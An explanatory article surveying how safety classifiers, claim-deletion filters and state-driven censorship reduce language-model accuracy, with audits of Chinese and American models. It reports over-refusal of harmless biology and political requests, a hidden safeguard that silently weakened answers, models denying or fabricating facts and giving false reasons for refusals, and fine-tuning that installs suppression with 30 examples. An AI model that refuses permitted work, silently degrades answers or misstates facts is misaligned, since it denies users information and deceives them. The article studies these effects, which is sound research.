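The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which senses detect chemicals. The estimates are rough because there were only 15 questions per subject. The true rate for college medicine, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. But the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

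The same model refused 0.01% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test and blocked 36% of the questions in the outside test. The tests used different questions, and the difference in how they counted refusals probably matters too. Anthropic ran its test with model switching active, so an answer from the weaker model would not count as a refusal, while the outside test recorded an error message whenever a classifier acted.

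Most of these blocks were also deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful requests can look like ordinary research. By August, the company had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, and the company expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so the company still did not consider the model usable for professional biology research.

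How much accuracy a user loses depends on what replaces the blocked answer. Suppose the classifiers flag a share f of a user's questions, and the stronger model would answer a share s of those correctly and the weaker model a share w. Falling back to the weaker model for these questions lowers the user's accuracy by f·(s − w), and refusing to answer them lowers it by f·s. If s is 90% and w is 80%, a user with 5% of questions flagged loses 0.5 percentage points through fallback and 4.5 through refusals. A user who asks only about a blocked subject loses 10 points through fallback and 90 through refusals.

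Independent tests by the company Vals AI showed a similar contrast, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, the second best score of any model. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. If Fable 5 was about 93% accurate on the questions it did answer, the classifiers must have stopped roughly 40% of all the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

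The article also reports fallback on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where Fable 5 still ranked first, and on about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. On that test, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks on which Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the 5-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much the switch lowered the pass rate.

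*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends fallback by arguing that without these classifiers, users would have had Opus for every question rather than an unrestricted Fable. Compared with that, occasional fallback raises overall accuracy, even if biologists benefit little. The argument is reasonable for a model its developer would otherwise have held back, but it doesn't justify blocking questions about giraffes once a more precise classifier is available.

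Users also need to know which model answered. The first version of Anthropic's system card for Fable described safeguards that made the model less effective at some tasks in developing advanced AI models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out that users would not be told when this happened. The company replaced the hidden measure with a visible fallback and updated the system card on June 11, two days after launch. An answer weakened without notice is worse for users than a refusal, because they have no reason to check it or ask another model.

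Even visible fallback can affect later questions, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a document can trigger fallback even when the question is harmless. For example, a virology paper attached to a question about Herman Leonard's studio could change which model answers.

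Later models use the same approach with different settings. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic also reroutes or blocks a narrow set of requests sent to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

Measuring rare mistakes takes a large test. With help from the US nuclear security agency, Anthropic used hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, to test a classifier that detects questions about nuclear weapons. Even if a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 harmless prompts, it could still wrongly block as many as 1% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

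### Deleting doubtful claims

A filter can also look for claims that are likely to be false. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain claims from each answer so that a chosen share of answers contains no false claim. The developer sets α, the share of answers that may still contain an error, and collects n sample answers that people have checked claim by claim. The method has four steps:

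1. Split each sample answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
2. For each answer, find the safe threshold, which is the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims.
3. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and join the rest into a text.

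The best practical score in the paper counts how many of five further drafts contain the same claim. Suppose a short biography of Leonard says he was a photographer (score 5), had a studio in Greenwich Village (4), opened it in 1949 (3) and was born in Pennsylvania (2). Only the date is false. The safe threshold is 4, and removing the claims that score lower removes the false date but also the correct birthplace.

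A short argument proves the guarantee. With 49 sample answers and α = 0.2, the method uses the 40th threshold. A new answer has a safe threshold of its own, which is equally likely to take any of the 50 possible places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the 40th is therefore 40/50, or 80%. In general, if there are no ties,

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof holds even if the confidence scores are poor. The method then meets its guarantee by deleting more of the answer, possibly all of it, since an empty answer contains no false claims.

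The guarantee requires the sample questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from the same pool. A developer who calibrates the method on biographies can't rely on the guarantee for medical questions, or after replacing the model. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a rate of 80% could combine 95% for famous people with 50% for obscure ones. As with the agreement test, an error that the model repeats in every draft will usually pass the filter.

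The guarantee also holds on average over possible sets of sample answers. For a given set of 49 sample answers and a guarantee of 80%, the true rate would typically lie between about 74% and 86%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions at random into samples and tests, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, and checked the claims themselves. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to 80%, but the method removed around half of all claims. For Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by around 15 percentage points. For mathematics, removing about a tenth of the steps raised it by a similar amount. GPT-4 is now an old model. The guarantee would also hold for a newer one,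 but the share of claims removed could be quite different.

Users lose information when the filter shortens answers. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, and the filter left only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a statement about award nominations, but kept his career, his books and his teaching. The filtered biography is still useful as an outline of his life, but not for finding his birthday.

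Claim deletion therefore gives users fewer statements, but more of the answers are free of errors. The safety filters make misuse harder but reduce accuracy on some subjects, each in a different way. A model trained without data on a subject may still answer questions about it and get some wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Refusals remove both correct and false answers. Fallback to a weaker model keeps most of the correct answers but replaces some with that model's mistakes. All three filters can leave accuracy almost unchanged on subjects far from the dangerous one. The largest losses are on harmless questions about biology, chemistry and medicine.

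## Audits of political censorship in models on the market

Anthropic decided for itself which biology questions Fable 5's classifiers would block. In China, the government also requires developers to restrict political content. Outside researchers have tried to measure the effect by asking many models the same political questions and counting the refusals, omissions and false statements.

### The rules for Chinese developers

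The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also prohibits false information and requires developers to make their models' output more accurate. It doesn't state which duty comes first when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

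Developers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. If they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model with further training and report the matter to the authorities, who can suspend the service in serious cases.

National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set pass marks for these duties. Developers build three question banks and test the model on a random sample from each.

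| Questions | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering 31 listed risks, such as harming the state's image | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| That the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| That the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that avoided politics altogether could fail the last test, because its questions must cover China's political system, ethnic groups and history. Training the model to give approved answers is a safer way to pass, so the rules will probably lead to selective answers as well as refusals. Developers may write the questions themselves. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, points out that a model could therefore pass and still refuse many harmless questions close to a sensitive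 subject.

A newer national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since November 2025. It keeps the 90% pass mark and also requires models to answer every question unless it is obviously extreme or obviously seeks illegal or "unhealthy" content.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics in the form "Please tell me about ..." The subjects come from events that censors removed from social media, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually, and Human Rights Watch reports on China. Because these subjects are mostly sensitive, the results don't measure how often an ordinary user encounters censorship. For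 most models, they repeated all the questions in random order in 100 separate conversations. They asked every model in Chinese and all but Ernie Bot in English.

A program counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". This method agreed with other evaluations more than 90% of the time, but it counts honest abstentions as refusals. A reply was "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct answer. A reply about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. This measure covers omissions as well as errors, so a reply with no false statements could count as completely inaccurate.

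The table shows results for questions in Chinese, averaged over the temperature settings (which control how random the answers are) in Pan and Xu's supplement. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming the inaccuracy rates are shares of all replies, including refusals.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
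| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% | 35% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | 3% | | |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | | |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 7% | 7% |

BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate was as low as GPT-4o's only because BaiChuan refused most of the questions. About one in five of the answers it did give was completely inaccurate. ChatGLM performed about as well as GPT-4 on this measure. In the supplement's statistical comparison with GPT-3.5, only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot had significantly higher inaccuracy rates, although the paper describes the Chinese models in general as less accurate.

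The accuracy scoring agreed with human judgments in 83% of cases, so differences of a few points mean little. DeepSeek's rate is 12 points above GPT-4's, which is harder to explain by random scoring errors. The measured gap could still be larger than the real one if the scoring was harsher on evasive answers than people would be.

Pan and Xu also treat short answers as a sign of censorship, but this evidence is weaker. Once they removed refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 400 characters and ChatGLM's 447, compared with about 385 for GPT-4 and 320 for Llama 2. Only Ernie Bot's answers were clearly shorter than those of every American model.

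The completely inaccurate answers followed three patterns. In refutation, the model disputes the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In avoidance, the model leaves out the main facts. When asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In fabrication, the model makes up false information. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, although the question mentioned the prize.

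Users can easily disprove the claim about Liu by looking him up, but they may not notice that an answer about internet policy omits the Great Firewall. Fabrication is also the weakest sign of censorship, because a model that never learned who Liu was might invent a biography too. Pan and Xu acknowledge this. To distinguish censorship from a gap in what the model learned, researchers have to test whether it learned the fact.

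### Is regulation the cause?

Pan and Xu suggest that Chinese companies restrict their models' answers to comply with the Measures. The models might instead have learned from Chinese text that decades of censorship had already stripped of references to many events. Chinese developers might also have had fewer resources or different customers. Pan and Xu used three comparisons to test these alternatives.

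Refusals were more common when the question was in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between the Chinese and American models. The language of the training text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if it did, the Chinese models should refuse mainly in Chinese. But a model can carry what it learned in one language into another, and a company's own caution could also affect answers in both languages.

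The next comparison used 30 less sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, China's Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these, which suggests that the larger gap was not due to a general lack of ability or a general tendency to refuse. It is weaker evidence against missing training text as the cause. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects by judgment and then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. Chinese training text is probably also more plentiful on subjects that pass this check. A model trained on little text about the other 115 might reply "I do not know", which the program would count as a refusal.

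The comparison by release date rules out the fewest alternative explanations. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, refused 10% of the questions, while the three later ones refused 32–60%. Refusals by the American models changed little over the same period, so there was no sign of a general trend toward more refusals. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive and don't claim to have identified a cause.

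Training text can also affect a model's answers without any order from a regulator. Osmonbekov, in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), describes an experiment that Hannah Waight and her co-authors published in *Nature*. They trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model gave an answer more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. The experiment shows that such text can cause favourable answers, but not that it causes refusals.

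The most direct evidence of government pressure is the regulator's own report on a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu cite. It describes how the company 360, among others, improved its models' ability to block politically sensitive content. Unlike a comparison of refusal rates, the report shows that companies changed their filters under official supervision, but it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate resulted from such pressure.

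Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the differences. Seven of the nine models date from 2023. They accessed the models through programming interfaces (APIs), and consumer apps can apply further restrictions. In their manual tests, some questions made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and then erase the whole conversation.

### Questions about other countries

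A political filter can also affect questions unrelated to politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

In April 2026, CEIAS tested whether restrictions on Chinese politics also change answers about other countries. It asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from the national cuisine to the treatment of political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0, for no unnecessary mention of China, to 3, for an answer that barely addressed the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia's commitment to peace and then wrote about the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

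In English, about 10% of answers about countries other than Taiwan (551 of 5,760) scored 2 or 3. The subject of the question affected the scores more than the country's relations with China did. The table shows how often answers scored 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
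| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Language mattered far more here than in Pan and Xu's study, which counted refusals in older models. An English-only audit of GLM-5 would have missed most of the problem. Qwen's answers hardly varied with language, but it was the most restricted model on the topic of Taiwan, with 97.5% of its answers scoring 2 or 3. When it was asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, its answer began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

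CEIAS asked each question only once per language and relied on an AI judge. It accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies, some of which may add their own system prompts. The study didn't check whether the answers were correct. An answer scored 3 would lower accuracy because the user learns almost nothing about the country, but it wouldn't necessarily contain a false statement.

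CEIAS attributes the spillover to China's regulations, but the Measures didn't require these answers for users outside mainland China, because Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public there. A likely reason for the spillover is that developers find it easier to train one model for every market than to maintain a separate version for foreign users.

The press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders tested the consumer chatbots DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen in 2025 for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. It set the accounts' location to New York and used more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. None of the chatbots gave any information about Liu Xiaobo's life. When asked to list Chinese Nobel laureates, DeepSeek displayed several scientists' names, but the whole answer vanished as soon as "Liu" began to appear. This suggests that some blocking happens after the model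 has started to write.

Of the three chatbots, DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes false or misleading. Qwen described reports of camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang as "baseless speculation", and Ernie called investigations into them "rumours" spread by hostile forces. DeepSeek's open refusals may do less harm than such answers.

Unlike CEIAS, Reporters Without Borders found almost identical results in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. It published examples but no refusal or error rates, so the two audits are hard to compare. DeepSeek and Baidu, Ernie's developer, didn't answer its questions about data sources and moderation. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, replied only that it was working to "build governance capabilities".

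An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, comes closer to measuring false answers. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. This figure combines both failures, so the share of answers that asserted something false could be lower.

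Chinese developers also differ in what they let their models discuss, even though they are subject to the same national rules. The China Media Project found that DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 refused to discuss the 2023 trial of the journalist Huang Xueqin and the activist Wang Jianbing, while Ernie and Doubao gave detailed answers.

### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested American models as well as Chinese ones. The Board reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms and is funded by Meta through an independent trust. In March 2026, it gave seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two prompts asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for an opinion, and two concerned violence against those in power.

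The Board used the same prompts for five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that lack such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the prompts named four targets, such as the leader and the government as a whole, and the Board repeated every prompt five times. It sent all requests in English from Australia and switched off the hosting companies' optional content filters. An automated classifier identified the refusals and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

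On average, the models refused 34% of requests for criticism in the restrictive group and 14% in the permissive group. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group, with a plausible range from about 3 to 27. The range is wide partly because each group contains only five places. Refusal rates also differed greatly between models, as these results for eight of the ten show.

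| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Chinese regulation can't be the only explanation, since three American models show a gap at least as large as DeepSeek's. A single company policy probably doesn't explain Google's results either, because Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about the restrictive group and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

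The Board calls the effect "censorship-by-proxy", meaning that a model applies a government's speech restrictions to people who aren't subject to that government's laws. A demonstrator in Brisbane, for instance, might get less help with a flyer about Saudi Arabia than with one about the United States, although Australian law allows both. The term doesn't imply that any government asked for this. In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor writes that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by developers rather than deliberate censorship. Pan and Xu use "censorship" more narrowly, for restrictions that a government requires companies to carry out.

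Speech laws are not the only possible explanation for the gap. The flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so it was reasonable to infer that someone would hand out the flyer there and risk arrest. The test therefore didn't reproduce the Brisbane example. The limerick prompt mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often.

The opinion prompts partly support this explanation. When models advised against joining a protest, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for the restrictive group, compared with 12% for the permissive group. But the Board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it gave an answer.

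Local law also poorly explains the results for Taiwan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwanese targets, but only 7.5% of requests about targets in the other four permissive places. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, so the model may have been reacting to how contested the subject is.

The other prompts showed no such gap in refusals. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused more than 90% of the prompts about violence. The opinions they gave could still differ sharply. For example, all 60 of DeepSeek V3.2's opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable.

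The developers have said little in response. Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment to Fortune and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't reply. The Associated Press also contacted several AI companies and received no immediate replies, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

Refusing to write criticism is different from misstating a fact. A request for a limerick about the king of Thailand has no correct answer, unlike the question about Herman Leonard's studio. A model could refuse to write the limerick and still explain accurately what Thai law forbids people to say about the king. DeepSeek's refusal rate of about 36% in Pan and Xu's study is for requests for information, whereas DeepSeek V3.2's similar rate of 35% in the Board's study is for requests for persuasion or satire. The Board's refusal rates therefore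 don't measure whether these models answer factual questions about the same governments correctly.

A refusal can include a false statement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it produced all five flyers that the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

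## Tests of what censored models know

A model that calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist may never have learned who he was, or it may have learned the facts from its training text and later been fine-tuned to deny them. If no reply appears, a separate filter may have removed it. Counting refusals and errors can't distinguish these causes, but each would lead to different results in further tests.

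| Test | Facts missing from the training text | Fine-tuning to refuse or deny | Separate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question many times | Right answers only as often as guessing would produce them | Stock phrases, with an occasional detailed right answer | An error message or a vanished answer |
| Ask in another language | Failure in every language | Possibly a full answer | Depends on what the filter looks for |
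| Train the model on honest answers about other subjects | No gain in facts | More right answers | Blocking continues |
| Run the downloaded model privately | Same failure | Same failure | The block disappears |
| Compare the server's data with the screen | They match | They match | The data contain text or error codes that the screen doesn't show |

The causes can also combine, since a company can put a filter around a model that it has already trained to avoid a subject.

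### A test bed for honesty

Researchers who study dishonest models usually have to train them to be dishonest first. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, which already give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects. The larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers chose 100 questions with low average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. This selection favours questions that Qwen tends to answer falsely, so the results don't show how often it misleads people who ask about Chinese politics.

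The researchers got the facts for the answer key by having GPT-4.1-mini, which discusses these subjects freely, answer each question 20 times. They split the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen protests, the facts include candles and the image of Tank Man.

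The Qwen models then answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash identified refusals and marked each fact as stated, contradicted or absent. It also gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 based on accuracy and completeness. The researchers tried a system prompt that asked for honest or neutral answers. They also tried fine-tuning the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects.

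| Model | Honesty score | Facts stated in an average answer | Answers that contradict a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, unchanged | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, honesty prompt | 52.3 | 57.2% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 32B, honesty training | 52.0 | 55.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, unchanged | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, honesty prompt | 19.8 | 17.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, honesty training | 40.2 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
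| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% |

Honesty training almost quadrupled the number of facts in the smaller model's answers. The training examples contained nothing about these subjects, so most of the additional facts must already have been in the model. But the training reduced falsehoods much less than it increased facts, and more than a third of the smaller model's answers still contradicted a fact.

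Training on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, so honesty training may work partly by weakening the earlier fine-tuning. Methods that changed only the text given to the model had a larger effect on bigger models. Honesty scores rose from 15.3 to 82.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 27.1 to 75.6 for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues showed the larger Qwen model its own answers but presented them as another model's. It flagged 81% of the untruthful answers and 8% of the truthful ones. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 90% and 6%. These figures exclude answers on which the measures of honesty disagreed, which probably makes the task look easier. The model may also have detected the tone of official statements rather than their errors.

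### Stored facts and lucky guesses

One right answer among ten may be a lucky guess. Even if a date has 20 equally plausible values, ten random guesses include the right one 40% of the time. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten answers, they counted a fact as known if the model stated it more often than contradicted it, so a single mention could be enough. A model is unlikely to guess the name of a statue, but it might infer from a question about Uyghur culture that the government restricted something. Running the same test on a model known to lack the facts would show how many of them a model can guess.

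A model may have stored a fact that never appears in its answers. The unchanged smaller Qwen model neither stated nor contradicted 29.8% of the facts in ten answers per question. After honesty training, that share fell to 6.6%. The model may lack the remaining facts, or the training may have failed to get the model to state them.

Asking in another language can show that a model knows the answers to some questions it refuses. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, and missing facts can't explain those refusals because it had answered in English.

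Frank also suppressed the internal activity that marks a question as politically sensitive. Across three models, one of them Microsoft's, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and partly accurate ones from 5 to 7. The gain was small partly because these models already answered most of the questions at least partly correctly. In Qwen3-8B, the change ended the refusals, but 39% of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model stores its facts and its signal for sensitivity together, so suppressing one damages the other. The wrong answers therefore don't show that Qwen3-8B never learned about Tiananmen.

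Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, can also be misleading as tests of knowledge. Frank's probes perfectly separated sensitive questions from harmless ones in all nine models. But in Qwen3-8B, a probe did equally well on questions about food and technology, and on labels assigned at random, because a classifier with about 4,000 inputs can fit almost any division of 48 examples. When Frank tested the probes on subjects left out of their training, the best were 94–100% accurate. The models therefore do seem to recognise political sensitivity, but these results don't show whether they know the answers to the sensitive questions.

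Another approach compares the probabilities that a model gives to true and false sentences. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) does this for 31 facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model strongly favoured the true statement that China's government used military force against the Tiananmen protesters. But it gave a higher probability to a false alternative than to the true statement that censors remove references to the massacre. The first result suggests that the model has learned the fact. The second could be due to gaps in the training text, later training or merely the wording of the sentences.

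### Filters outside the model

Researchers can detect a separate filter by comparing what a server sends with what the user sees. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues did this for five chatbot services in March 2025 and reported the results in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 sensitive questions and asked each service every question five times in English, five times in simplified Chinese and five times in traditional Chinese, which made 1,200 attempts per service. A program typed the questions into each service's website, recorded the screen and decrypted the traffic between browser and server.

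When the program asked Qwen who leads China, the model correctly named Xi Jinping. The server sent that answer, but a filter then replaced it on the screen with a content warning.

All five services could filter the question, or the answer while it was being written. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also block a reply after a web search, and Baidu-Chat could stop before the search returned any results. The table's totals for Qwen and Doubao are calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows blocks as a share of blocks and model refusals combined.

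| Service | Blocks in 1,200 attempts | Most common stage | Refusals by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 504 | Answer (79% of blocks) | None reported | 100% |
| Kimi | 384 | Answer (53%) | 8 | 98% |
| DeepSeek | 230 | Answer (62%) | 36 | 86% |
| Qwen | 223 | Question (74%) | 2 | 99% |
| Doubao | 62 | Question (89%) | 11 | 85% |

Filters therefore caused about 96% of the outright suppression in these tests. Without the filters, the models might still have refused some of the blocked questions. The count also leaves out evasive and false answers. In one of five answers about why Foreign Minister Qin Gang lost his post, Qwen called his removal a normal rotation of officials, and no filter blocked this misleading answer. The other four answers mentioned reports of an affair.

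The results of repeated attempts are also consistent with a separate filter. In four of the services, a question blocked at the input stage was blocked every time. But of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had answers blocked in all five attempts, as one would expect if the filter reacted to what the model wrote each time.

Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were almost as long as complete ones, so the models had often nearly finished when the block came. Ablove and colleagues didn't check whether the blocked answers were true, so the number of blocks doesn't measure how many correct answers were lost.

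### Reasoning, answers and downloaded weights

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They asked the model in Chinese, through DeepSeek's programming interface, to comment on each topic.

Twelve requests produced only an error message or a blank reply, which suggests a separate filter. In another 72 cases, about 11% of the total, the reasoning contained at least one key term from the topic but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 harmless topics. The measure only checks for key terms, so an answer could repeat a name and still omit what the person did. The comparison also can't show whether the model had learned to change the subject or whether the service intervened between the reasoning and the answer.

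Researchers can avoid a service's own filter by downloading a model's weights (its parameters) and running the model themselves. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 still suppressed answers when run this way. The researchers collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 suppressed but three American models didn't treat as unsafe. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock reply favourable to China and refused the rest. It skipped its reasoning in these replies, so comparing its reasoning with its answers wouldn't detect the suppression.

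DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, suppressed only about 13% of the same prompts. The gap is partly due to the prompts being chosen because R1 suppressed them, but it is so large that R1's later training probably caused much of the suppression.

DeepSeek's chatbot also has both kinds of restriction. In the tests by Ablove and colleagues, its 36 refusals began with "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", the same sentence that R1 produced when run from its downloaded weights. This supports counting them as refusals by the model rather than filter blocks.

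*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused requests about China more often than otherwise identical requests about foreign or fictional countries. This was true even of models with downloadable weights, so a filter on a company's own website can't be the whole explanation. The experiments can't separate the effects of the different layers of restriction.

Installing such behaviour takes very little training. Naseh and colleagues added 30 suppressed answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on them. The model then suppressed its answers to 95.5% of 200 other prompts about Taiwan, and to some prompts on other sensitive subjects. As with the filters on dangerous subjects, general test scores hardly changed. The model scored 81.2% on a mathematics test, against 84.6% after the same training without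 the 30 answers, and 43.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 41.9%.

Refusal rates can also fall without any gain in accuracy. Frank found that Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But an AI judge rated the newer models' answers 5 out of 5 for official framing. A single judge's score is only a rough measure, but it shows why a test of knowledge has to examine what the answers claim.

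### Versions retrained to answer

The search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1 1776. When Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 prompts, it suppressed none.

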